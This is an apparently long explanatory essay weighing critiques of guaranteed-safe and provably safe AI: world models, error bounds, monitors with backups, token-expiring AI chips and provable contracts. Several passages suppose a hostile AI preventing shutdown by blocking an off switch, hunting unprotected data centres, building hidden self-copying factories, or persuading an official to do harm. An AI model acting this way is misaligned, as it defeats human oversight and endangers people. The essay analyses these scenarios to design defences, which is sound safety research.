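Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework hasn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to convince him that the world model matches the real world and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing their worries and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem. He adds that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. For example, he reports that biologists recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and that they have little idea what it does.

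For the clinic, threat modelling might be a meeting where doctors ask what happens if a parent misreads the thermometer or the nearest surgery is closed on Sundays. Anyone who builds a world model needs the same list of hazards, but a formal model also makes it possible to check how they combine. Twenty hazards that may or may not occur can combine in about a million ways, and a verifier can check all of them, far more than doctors could discuss in a meeting. This helps when parts that look safe separately are dangerous together, as in the attack on WPA2. But in that case, researchers learned from the attack what their model had to include.

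Andrew Dickson, another critic whom Ammann answers, makes three objections to the world model.

The first, like Fetzer's, is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. He argues that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of what an AI system does over short periods. He adds that proving a drone could never hurt anyone would be worth a great deal of money, so several examples should come to mind if such proofs were remotely practical, but he knows of none.

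Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He thinks the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one exceptionally simple cell, made of two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year has about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes. Even if human cells were that simple and never interacted, simulating one body for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation. He thinks a chatbot that might spread false information is even harder to model, because its replies could end up in a private email or a political speech, and nobody can know in advance whose minds to model.

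Third, a simulation needs a starting state, and Dickson doubts that anyone could measure one. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

The market argument has some merit. Omohundro grants that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of big obstacles, though he expects AI to make proofs far easier to produce. But easier proofs would not by themselves provide a world model. The second and third objections are strongest against exact simulation, which most proponents don't think they need. Whether a coarser model is good enough depends on the case.

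### A database server with an unknown bug

Dickson's examples involve bodies or minds, but a commenter on his essay describes a case that involves neither. The commenter likes proof-carrying code and thinks it is realistic to prove that a program never overflows its memory buffers or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But the commenter asks how anyone would prove that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's MySQL database server.

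The theorem might look like this:

for every server s that the program can reach, and every sequence of requests r that it can send, s still works properly after r.

Everything here is digital, so anyone with a copy of the server can reproduce its behaviour exactly, including its bugs. But the prover needs a model of s, and if an engineer writes that model from the server's manual, the model will leave out the bugs. The proof can then succeed even though the program triggers one. If the model is the server's actual code, it contains the bugs, and a verifier might find them. However, the program can also reach many other systems, and the model would have to include the code of each one. "Works properly" also needs its own specification, since deleting a table of data may be a disaster or routine housekeeping, depending on what its owner wanted.

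An engineer could avoid all this by requiring that the program affect nothing outside itself, but such a program would be useless. Omohundro prefers to start by proving that the infrastructure withstands attack. The people who build a server have all of its code, so they can try to prove that no sequence of requests makes it leak or lose data. The commenter agrees that it is much easier to prove that software is secure against others than to prove that it won't harm them.

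This is a good answer for new servers, but it doesn't protect old ones. Omohundro expects a difficult transition in which systems not designed for verification remain open to attack. The answer also doesn't work for people, because no one can redesign a child's parents to react safely to every possible reply.

### Does physics already supply the model?

Dickson claims that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro answers that physics does have one for everything in ordinary human experience. He relies on Carroll (2021), who argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that our best current theory, the Core Theory, will remain accurate for everyday purposes whatever physicists discover next. The Core Theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity. It belongs to a class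 of theories whose mathematics specifies where they apply, and physicists have tested it at all the energies that matter in biology, chemistry and technology. Omohundro puts the limit at 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10.

Dalrymple and colleagues would build their Level 4 models on such theories. The specification would also require the system to stay within the conditions in which the theories are known to be accurate.

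Other participants in the discussion disputed whether the Core Theory can explain even the freezing of water. One, who had worked on molecular simulations, laid out the steps:

1. Leave out gravity between molecules and the weak nuclear force, which make no noticeable difference.
2. Calculate the atomic nuclei from the strong nuclear force. Supercomputers can do this for about two nuclear particles, but an oxygen nucleus has 16, so physicists need an approximation.
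3. Describe everything else as nuclei, electrons and light, using quantum electrodynamics. Two very different measurements of this theory's central constant agree to one part in a hundred million.
4. Simulate many molecules together, with further approximations, and find the temperature at which they freeze.

This participant was confident that an imaginary computer with unlimited power could skip the approximations and still get the right freezing point. An opponent replied that scientists choose their approximations with constant help from experiments, and choose different ones for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors. The opponent argued that someone who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen water freeze would not know that high pressure produces a form of ice called Ice VII.

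They could both be right. The laws of physics may determine when water freezes even if nobody can work it out from the laws alone. A third participant pointed out that Carroll claims only that the laws determine what happens, while a verifier needs to be able to work it out from them. Writing down the exact quantum state of 300 particles with two states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a Level 4 model has to use approximations, with a proof for each that the error stays within a known bound. Good approximations often lack such a proof. The simulation specialist mentioned that for decades the standard way of calculating an important electrical property of semiconductors gave values that were too low, and that scientists knew this but used it anyway. The specialist, who defended Omohundro on the physics, probably agreed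 with the critics about formal verification.

Even a perfect theory of physics would leave gaps in a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which people have to infer from data because nobody can deduce it from physical laws. Someone also has to define which arrangements of atoms count as a poisoned person.

Omohundro replies, more practically, that engineers don't start from atoms. Each branch of engineering has its own models and design rules, backed by experiments. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, and she writes that this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that nobody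 has certified a limit on this model's error. A robot can also win at table tennis while missing one ball in twenty, so its success is weak evidence that such a model could support a safety guarantee.

### Guarantees from rough measurements

Ammann answers the objection about starting points by arguing that only exact predictions need complete measurements. Omohundro's example of a weight on a spring shows how this can work. If x is the weight's distance from its resting place, m its mass, v its speed and k the stiffness of the spring, the weight obeys

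m · d²x/dt² = −kx.

Its energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². The rate at which the energy changes is

dE/dt = v · (m · d²x/dt² + kx) = 0,

so E stays the same forever. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never be larger than √(2E/k). If the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and we know only that the energy is at most 1 joule, the weight will never move more than 10 centimetres from its resting place. We don't need to know where it started or simulate its motion.

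Dickson's third objection is therefore too strong as a general rule. But this proof depends on a quantity that stays constant and limits the thing we care about. One participant doubted that such a quantity exists for a complex mind built from neural networks, and nobody has found one that limits how ill a feverish child can get. Without one, a small error can grow quickly. If it doubles at every step, it will be about a billion times larger after 30 steps.

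The proof also fails if somebody pushes the weight, because a push adds energy. The engineer then has to assume a limit on the pushes. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a push would include anything its users might do after reading a reply.

### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, and they point out that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They propose listing a set of behaviours that each person might show and having the verifier check that the specification holds for every one. This works in the chess checker described earlier because the rules leave the opponent only about 30 moves to choose from.

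No rules limit what parents do. In the clinic's model, the limit came from the assumption that between 70% and 95% of parents follow the advice to see a doctor. The guarantee changes with that assumption:

| Assumed chance that parents follow "see a doctor" | Guaranteed chance of avoiding the complication |
|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.80 |

Only the last row is certain to include the truth. But if parents might do anything, the reply "wait" also gets 0.80, so the verifier can't distinguish good advice from bad. The narrower ranges are more useful, but they might exclude the truth.

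The clinic could survey parents to choose a range. The survey would show how parents reacted to the replies they received, but a program that writes its own replies can produce wording that none of them saw. This is especially worrying because Ammann wants guaranteed safe AI to deal with systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology (a model that includes everything people might do). In another comment, a critic calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and informative.

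This claim is too strong in general, since the model of the spring is both. It is more convincing for free conversation, because a set wide enough to contain every reaction to every possible message would probably include parents who do the opposite of what they are told.

### Learned and AI-written world models

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers may not be able to write an accurate world model by hand for systems as complicated as people, economies and ecosystems, in which case a machine would have to learn or write it. They warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. One response is to keep many candidate models and weight them by how well they fit the data.

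Zou (2026) argues in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that learned world models have become good at prediction, but that safety engineers also need explicit assumptions, limits on uncertainty and causal relationships, which the models often don't include. Predicting what is likely to happen is different from working out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions.

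In an invented set of hospital records, doctors saw 1,000 feverish children. They sent the 50 with meningitis to hospital, where 5 died, and the other 950 home, where all recovered. A network trained only on the advice and outcomes will predict a 10% death rate after "go to hospital" and 0% after "stay at home". These predictions fit the records perfectly, but a verifier that used them as a world model would approve a program that sends every child home, including those with meningitis. Adding the children's symptoms to the data would help, unless the doctors had also relied on something nobody wrote down, such as how a child looked.

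Language models can also write world models as probabilistic programs, which include random choices and so describe both what might happen and how likely it is. Dalrymple and colleagues like this approach because people can read the programs, and they expect the main difficulty to be making them accurate enough. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a formal model written by AI can be correct and still be very hard to prove anything about, because a modeller often has to make choices with the prover's abilities in mind. A model with thousands of interacting variables might match a clinic's records closely but be too complex for the prover to handle.

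### What if the model is slightly wrong?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to worries about accuracy that a guarantee can take the model's own uncertainty into account. They give a simple formula. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its specification for n steps according to the world model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Then the policy meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

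(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | Time | Probability of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | just under 3 hours | 99% |
| 100,000 | about 28 hours | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | about 12 days | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | about 4 months | 0.005% |

For 99% confidence over a year, ε would have to be about 3 in 10 billion. The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because it counts every error in the model as a violation of the specification, and many errors would do no harm.

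But we can multiply the probabilities like this only if we know that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, given that the model has been right so far. Suppose a fault is certain to occur exactly once in a million steps, at a random step. Seen from the start, the chance of the fault at any particular step is one in a million, but the chance of completing all million steps without it is zero, not the 37% that multiplying would give.

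The formula also doesn't include a way to find ε. Testing is the obvious way. To be 95% confident that ε is no more than one in a million, engineers would need about three million independent test steps without an error. They would also need a way to notice errors, and the test conditions would have to match those in real use. But Dalrymple and colleagues write that we should assume conditions will change, partly because powerful AI creates new situations.

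Planning can also lead a system to the model's errors. Suppose a system chooses among 1,000 plans, and the model is right about all of them except one dangerous plan, which it wrongly rates as the safest and best. A random choice would land on the dangerous plan once in 1,000 times, but a system that picks the highest-rated plan would choose it every time. So ε has to hold for the situations that this policy brings about, and a model's average accuracy on a test doesn't measure that. Filtering the plans through a verifier won't fix this, because any dangerous plan that a correct verifier approves is one the model gets wrong.

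### Monitors and short guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If they differ, a simpler and more trustworthy backup takes over. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether that model still fits. The critic who used the word "risible" thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. The critic is right that such a conditional guarantee is weaker than most people would expect from the word "guaranteed".

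Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller may act only while a cautious backup could still return the system to safety, so the verifier needs to look only a couple of steps ahead. This suits a machine that can slow down and stop. At the clinic, the first sign of trouble may be a child's arrival at hospital the next morning, hours after the parents followed the advice, when it is too late for a backup to withdraw it.

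Another suggestion is to approve the system for a limited time and verify it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but the risks still add up. If each run of 10,000 steps has a 99% guarantee, the guarantee for a hundred runs together falls back to 37%, unless people improve the model between runs or the monitor catches its errors in time.

### Does a dangerous AI need a predictable world?

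Some critics think the world is too chaotic for anyone to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that in many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system carries out complicated plans very reliably. If it can do that, they argue, the world must be predictable enough for people to model it accurately enough too.

This is a good reply to anyone who believes both that AI could reliably take over the world and that nobody could ever predict what AI systems will do to it. But an attacker and a defender need different knowledge. The attacker has to find one plan that works:

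there is a plan p such that p probably causes a disaster.

The verifier has to rule out every such plan:

for every plan p that the system might carry out, p almost certainly causes no disaster.

A plan can succeed reliably even if no one could have written down in advance a model of everything that would happen. A burglar who knows about one unlocked window can rob a house without knowing about the other windows. Planners can also correct their mistakes as they go. A chess grandmaster beats a beginner almost every time without predicting the beginner's moves, because she sees each move before choosing her own.

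Even if the AI system contains an accurate world model, that model may be in its weights, where people can't read it, and they don't trust the system itself. The argument also doesn't apply to accidental harm. For example, a chatbot that doesn't understand meningitis can still tell a parent not to worry about a rash that is a symptom of it.

### Every method makes assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues reply, most generally, that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false. A company that relies only on testing its chatbot, for example, assumes that real users will resemble the testers. A world model makes such assumptions explicit. Ammann adds that, unless someone fully solves the problem of giving AI the right goals, it isn't clear that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches.

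Engineers in other fields have done well with imperfect models. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and a better theory of engineering, which didn't require simulating every atom in a bridge, later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is limited because a planning system may search for weaknesses in the engineer's calculations, which a bridge can't do.

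The reply rebuts the complaint that a proof is worthless because its model might be wrong, since the same complaint would apply to every other method. But methods can depend on their assumptions to different degrees. If doctors read a thousand of the program's replies and find three bad ones, they learn something about those replies while assuming very little about parents. A guarantee about every future conversation covers much more, but it requires correct assumptions about every family that might use the program.

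Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method. That seems right about guarantees, but people can often reduce a danger they can't model. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply, years before anyone had a good theory of infection.

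Making assumptions explicit is still an advantage. A doctor who sees the range from 0.7 to 0.95 can object that far fewer parents will go out on a winter night, but she would miss the same assumption if it were hidden in a network's weights. How much this helps depends on how many assumptions there are. Those for seL4 fit on a page, but a model of everyone who might use a general assistant would contain far more than any group of experts could check. The clinic could make its list much shorter by allowing the program to send only twenty replies, all written by doctors. It would then need to model only how parents react to those twenty messages.

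## Can the problem be avoided by proving narrower properties first?

The clinic could make its theorem easier to prove by limiting its program to twenty prepared replies, but the program would lose most of what it could do. Proponents of provably safe AI suggest starting instead with properties that are easy to state and leaving "causes no harm" for later. In the questions and answers at the end of their paper, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that work on provable safety can begin before anyone knows how to specify "Don't harm humans", because proofs of simpler properties, for example in computer security, would already make systems much safer.

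### Which properties are easy to state?

Their examples include secure cryptography, computers that nobody can access without valid credentials, and chips that run only approved code. They also suggest AI systems that expire on a set date, work only in permitted places, or shut down when their overseers stop renewing a permit. Dalrymple and colleagues call several of these low-hanging fruit and think such properties may be achievable even if the most ambitious forms of guaranteed safe AI are not.

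| Property | What the machine checks | What the proof takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters a computer without valid credentials | A password or key | The right person holds it |
| A chip runs only approved code | A signature or proof that comes with the code | Whoever approved the code, or chose what it had to prove, chose well |
| An AI system expires on a set date | A built-in clock | The clock is right |
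| An AI system works only in permitted places | A satellite positioning module | The reported position is true |
| An AI system stops when its permit runs out | The date and signature on the latest permit | The overseers notice danger and refuse to renew |
| A device erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it | Sensors inside the device | The sensors detect the attack |

These properties are easy to state because each concerns something a machine can read, such as a code, a date or a signature. Engineers can treat them as input–output properties, without defining harm or modelling the people affected. But each proof relies on a fact or decision whose correctness it doesn't establish.

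The permit is a good example. Tegmark and Omohundro describe AI chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, an idea they credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. If each token lasted 24 hours, the theorem would be:

for every time t, if the chip is computing at t, then it holds a token that the regulator signed less than 24 hours before t.

When the regulator stops issuing tokens, every such chip stops within a day. This has one advantage over an off switch, which an AI system could defeat by preventing people from pressing it. To keep these chips running, the system would need people to go on issuing tokens. But the theorem doesn't cover chips that work without tokens, and it doesn't establish when the regulator should stop issuing tokens.

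The rule about approved code depends on what "approved" means. If a regulator has signed the code, somebody had to judge it safe by other means, and if the code carries a proof, somebody had to choose the specification. Omohundro has suggested a basic specification for nearly all software, which would forbid memory errors, infinite loops and leaks of private information, among other things. This would prevent many accidents and attacks, but a chatbot could satisfy all of it and still tell parents to ignore the symptoms of meningitis.

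One reader of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper pointed out that training a neural network means running it before anybody has proved anything about it, which the rule seems to forbid. The reader suggested that it might be enough to prove that no information about the network can leave the computer except through the process that checks its safety. That property is also narrow, but it is hard to prove because a computer can leak information in so many ways.

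### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro want to enforce such rules with what they call provable contracts, secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. These generalise smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can, for example, release a payment once both sides have met the conditions. A provable contract could control a drone, a lock or a factory.

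In a machine that makes DNA to order, it might work like this:

1. A customer sends the machine an order with a digital signature.
2. A secure chip inside the machine checks the order and the signature against the contract.
3. If both comply, the chip uses a secret key to sign a permission. The pumps and valves don't run without one.
4. If sensors detect that someone is opening the chip, it erases the key, and the machine stops working.

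Engineers call the fourth step zeroisation. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields, and they would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. They also suggest a physical version, in which a device destroys dangerous chemicals or biological materials when someone breaks in. They acknowledge that an attacker can set off the sensors on purpose to disable the machine. A weapons laboratory may accept that risk, but a hospital might prefer a machine that keeps working when a sensor gives a doubtful reading, so the designers have to decide which failure is worse.

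Rules sometimes need to change, so Tegmark and Omohundro propose meta-contracts, which control how people create or change other contracts, for example by a vote. They write that a meta-contract at the highest level might encode basic human values that every other contract has to satisfy. People would have to solve the problem that the narrow properties were supposed to postpone before they could write that meta-contract.

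### Designing systems that people can verify

Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. People often cite this result about the halting problem as a reason why software can't be verified in general. Omohundro answers that engineers don't need to verify all software, because they can design their systems so that proofs about them are possible.

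The following program shows the difference:

```python
def steps(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3*n + 1
        count += 1
    return count
```

The program halves even numbers, triples odd ones and adds one, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. Whether it stops for every positive whole number is a notoriously hard problem called the Collatz conjecture. If the engineer changes the third line to `while n != 1 and count < 1000:`, proving that it stops becomes trivial, because the count goes up by one each time and the loop can't run more than a thousand times. The new program stops before reaching 1 for some numbers that the old one could have handled, but that is often worthwhile for safety.

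Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this approach to hardware. They describe an attack in which someone hides an extra capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. They therefore call for chip designs that guarantee inspectors will find alterations above a certain level with the available instruments.

In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro propose 14 projects of this kind, including libraries of reusable specifications and formal models of mechanical engineering. They expected AI to do most of the work soon. In their optimistic scenario, a model released in 2025 learns to write verified replacements for existing software, and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. That did not happen in 2025, which is a reason to be careful with their other forecasts,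 though it doesn't show that the plan is impossible.

### Nobody gets in without valid credentials

Tegmark and Omohundro say that it is "quite easy" to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A first attempt might be:

for every session s and time t, if the computer gives s access to an account at time t, then s presented a valid credential for that account before t.

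A session here is one connection to the computer. The theorem would be useful, because programmers keep finding serious flaws even in basic security software. It would rule out any bug that let an attacker skip the password check. But all of these break-ins are compatible with it:

- A thief logs in with a stolen password.
- An attacker persuades a help desk to reset a password, and the new password is valid.
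- An employee logs in properly and then copies secret files because someone is blackmailing her.
- An attacker learns a secret through a side channel, such as the time a calculation takes, without opening a session.
- An AI agent uses a password that its owner gave it, but does something the owner never wanted.

Tegmark and Omohundro are aware of several of these problems. They include password-reset infrastructure among the things that need protection, and cite a 2022 attack on the communications company Twilio that caused a security problem for 1,900 users of the encrypted messaging app Signal. They also cite a report in *The Independent* that hackers can work out passwords from the sound of typing, and they expect AI to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail.

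A computer that refuses everyone satisfies the specification, so a second clause is needed that requires the computer to admit anyone with a valid credential. The specification also doesn't require credentials to be hard to guess, so a missile launch system with the code 00000000 could satisfy it. Tegmark and Omohundro note that this was the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles for 15 years.

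Cryptographers deal with guessing by describing what the attacker can do. For example:

for every attacker who makes at most q guesses, the probability of getting in is at most q/N,

where N is the number of equally likely codes. If the code consists of eight random digits, N is 100 million, and a million guesses succeed with a probability of 1%. With a random key of 128 bits, the probability falls to about 3 in 10³³.

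This version contains a small world model, in which attackers only guess. In the comments on his post with Goldhaber, Omohundro agrees that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. For the most critical infrastructure, he wants that class to include any agent that obeys the laws of physics. Proving security against that class would be much harder. One of his examples is Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. He thinks a full defence will probably need a model of the chip's electromagnetism and materials. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting their hardware.

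Engineers could try to exclude thieves by requiring that the person presenting a credential be its owner, but this requirement concerns the world outside the computer, which receives only keystrokes or perhaps a fingerprint reading. A commenter with experience of cryptographic proofs adds that researchers took decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than those Omohundro wants to formalise.

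The first theorem is still useful. If a proof excludes every bug in the login program, defenders can spend their time on stolen passwords and deceived staff. The list of remaining dangers is short enough for people to read and discuss, unlike a specification of "causes no harm".

### A bet about a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro also propose a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He offered to bet that nobody would succeed, and one of the paper's co-authors accepted, staking $1,000 against his $10,000.

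The co-author wins only if someone produces a formally verified design and at least three working locks by the end of 2026, and experts try and fail to pick one by the end of 2027. The lock must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the experts must be able to study the design beforehand. The co-author later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started. So far, the bet is better evidence that few people are working on such projects than that the lock is impossible.

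In an ordinary lock, the part that senses the key's shape also checks whether it is correct, and lockpickers exploit this. Omohundro proposes separating these functions, so that an attacker can reach only the part that reads the key, which contains no information about the correct shape.

Commenters questioned what would count as picking the lock. They asked about an electronic device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, and about a robot arm that takes the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. One commenter argued that any definition would have holes nobody had anticipated, and that finding a good one was a large part of the challenge. They suggested letting a trusted third party decide whether the definition used in the proof was adequate, and the bettors did agree on an arbiter for disputes. If a proof about a lock needs an arbiter, a specification for a power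 station or a laboratory will need careful human judgement too.

### What should a DNA synthesiser refuse to make?

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a dangerous virus and hire a laboratory to make it. They claim that provably safe infrastructure could stop such an attack at every stage. AI systems for biochemical design would refuse any design that was not "provably safe for humans", and "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety".

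In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that this requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and that a proof would also require quantum chemistry. Dickson adds that a sequence can do harm in several different ways, so even a full simulation of how a virus affects the body would cover only one.

A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the real proposal was to check narrower questions, and that Dickson was attacking a more ambitious one. The commenter quoted Dalrymple and colleagues, who list DNA synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among their easy examples.

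The broad demand looks like this:

for every sequence s that the machine makes, and every use that anyone makes of s, nobody comes to harm.

The narrow one is:

for every order s, if s matches an entry on the list L, then the machine refuses s.

To prove the first, someone would need a definition of harm and a world model that covers both biology and what customers do with their orders. The second mentions only an order, a list and a rule for matching them, so an engineer who knows no biology could prove that the machine's code satisfies it. The proof can also be written to hold for every possible list, so biologists can add entries without needing a new proof. But it then holds for an empty list too, so all the knowledge about which sequences are dangerous has to come from the people who write the list and the matching rule.

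The commenter was right that the narrow proposal exists, but so does the broad one. It appears in the wording of Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario and in a detailed example from Dalrymple and colleagues. In that example, the system must reject any sequence that people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage human health, while recognising and accepting sequences with potential benefits. The world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", and the system must verify that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative limit. Dickson quoted this example, so he did not invent the broad proposal. His objections to it are convincing, but they don't refute the narrow proposal for a machine with a list.

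Something like the narrow version already exists, though without proofs. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. In 2024 the US government published a framework that linked federal research funding to buying from suppliers that screen orders.

Screening has well-known limits. A database can include only identified hazards, and experts don't always agree on which ones belong in it. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so a match may not indicate a hazard, and a specialist often has to review it. Rules also differ between countries, and not every supplier screens.

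Specialists are still needed to review the orders that a screening program flags. Suppose that one order in a million is dangerous, and that the program flags every dangerous order and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million orders, it flags about 10,000, and only one of them is dangerous. Even with a proof that the program flags every order that matches the list, a specialist would still have to decide which of the 10,000 to refuse. A broader matching rule might catch more dangerous orders, but it would usually give specialists more flagged orders to review.

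A proof would not remove these limits, but it could show that a machine applies its rule to every order and that users can't switch the rule off. This would be a real improvement, especially for a machine in a customer's own laboratory, where no supplier checks the orders.

Hatfield-Dodds suggests that anyone who thinks the specification is easy should try writing one for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on protection against dangerous DNA. People who develop vaccines and tests may have good reasons to order a sequence on the list. The machine could make exceptions for customers with a licence, but its safety would then depend on the licences, which could be stolen just as passwords can.

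In a discussion of the 2023 paper, Omohundro wrote that the first version of the proposal would probably be machine-checkable versions of rules people already follow, such as the US Centers for Disease Control's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Formalizing such rules is much more realistic than proving that a sequence is safe for humans, because experts have already made the difficult judgements. The proof would then guarantee that the machine follows the rules, even where the rules are bad.

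### How much safety do narrow properties add up to?

Goldhaber and Omohundro hope to enlarge the "formally safe zone", the part of the world's infrastructure that engineers have proved secure. They argue that AI takeover becomes harder as this zone grows. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend several layers of protection and consider water supplies, power grids and communication networks especially important.

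Layered safeguards can stop most attacks. If an attack requires five steps, and a safeguard at each step independently stops half of all attempts, only one attack in 32 succeeds. But a protected machine stops an attacker only if the attacker can't use an unprotected one instead. If 99 out of 100 data centres run only approved code, a hostile AI system can look for the hundredth. Narrow properties are therefore most useful where attackers have few alternatives. Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then AI chips and the factories and supply chains behind them. Giving the factories high priority seems sensible, since a rule built into new chips reaches every data centre that buys them.

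One commenter objected that an unsafe AI could act outside the protected infrastructure, for example by building hidden, self-copying factories underground or on another planet. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge". The peaceful future he envisions requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure.

He suggests that countries could watch for hidden AI systems using networks of sensors, each with a proof that it transmits nothing unless it detects a specified situation. Governments might accept these because they could be sure that the sensors weren't spying on anything else. He adds that he doesn't understand the dynamics very well yet. Someone would have to specify the situation, and "a hidden AI system is preparing an attack" is much harder to write as a formula than "this building uses more than 50 megawatts".

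An unsafe AI system may not need to hide, though. Secure infrastructure still has to carry emails, payments and medical advice, and AI could do much of its damage through these. For example, it could send a message over a perfectly secure network that persuades an official to do something terrible.

Another commenter complained that proofs about voting methods and markets left out many of the most serious dangers, such as AI-designed biological weapons, and that such a modest programme was no alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro answered that only the first stage was modest. He argued that without secure hardware, nobody could trust the more advanced contracts that come later.

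He is probably right about the order of work. But secure hardware can enforce a later contract only if someone can write it, and some later goals are much harder to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro say that anyone who wants an AI system that never lies, never escapes and never invents biological weapons has to impose those requirements and refuse to run any version that doesn't provably meet them. "Never lies" can't be reduced to a list or a clock. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark asks for harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". The narrow properties can make particular attacks much harder, but even together they don't make harm impossible.

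### From a tool to an agent

Some people hope to avoid dangerous AI agents by using AI only to build verified tools, which do a limited job or answer questions. Hatfield-Dodds likes such tools but thinks they are no substitute for other work on AI safety. As soon as a company releases one, he argues, somebody will ask it which action would be best and connect the answer to a robot. This takes only a few lines of code:

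```python
while True:
    scene = robot.look()
    move = tool.ask("What should the robot do next?", scene)
    robot.do(move)
```

The loop turns the tool into an agent without changing the tool itself, and a property proved for single answers doesn't necessarily hold for a sequence of them. Suppose the tool's makers have proved that it never recommends a move of more than 10 centimetres. The proof remains valid for every answer, but after a hundred 10-centimetre moves in the same direction, the robot is 10 metres away and may have left the building.

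A provable contract on the robot itself could help. If its motors block any move that would take it outside a marked area, the loop can't move it out of that area, whatever the tool recommends. Omohundro wants infrastructure to work this way, with machines that reject an AI system's requests unless the system proves that the requests obey the rules. This answers part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because the rule applies to the machine that acts, whoever writes the loop.

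A robot that stays inside its area can still knock over a child. To prevent that, the contract needs a limit on the robot's speed near people, which requires assumptions about how people move.

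## How have engineers written formal safety rules for cars and aircraft?

Car and aircraft engineers already write down assumptions about how people move, and some have used these assumptions in proofs. Their rules concern collisions, which are much easier to define than harm because they depend only on where things are. Even so, engineers have had to weaken the obvious specifications before they could prove anything.

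### Never causing a crash

No self-driving car that shares the road with people can satisfy the obvious specification that it never crashes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a motorway with other cars close to it on every side. If one of them swerves into it, the car in the middle can do nothing to prevent the crash. It can avoid such situations only by staying off the road.

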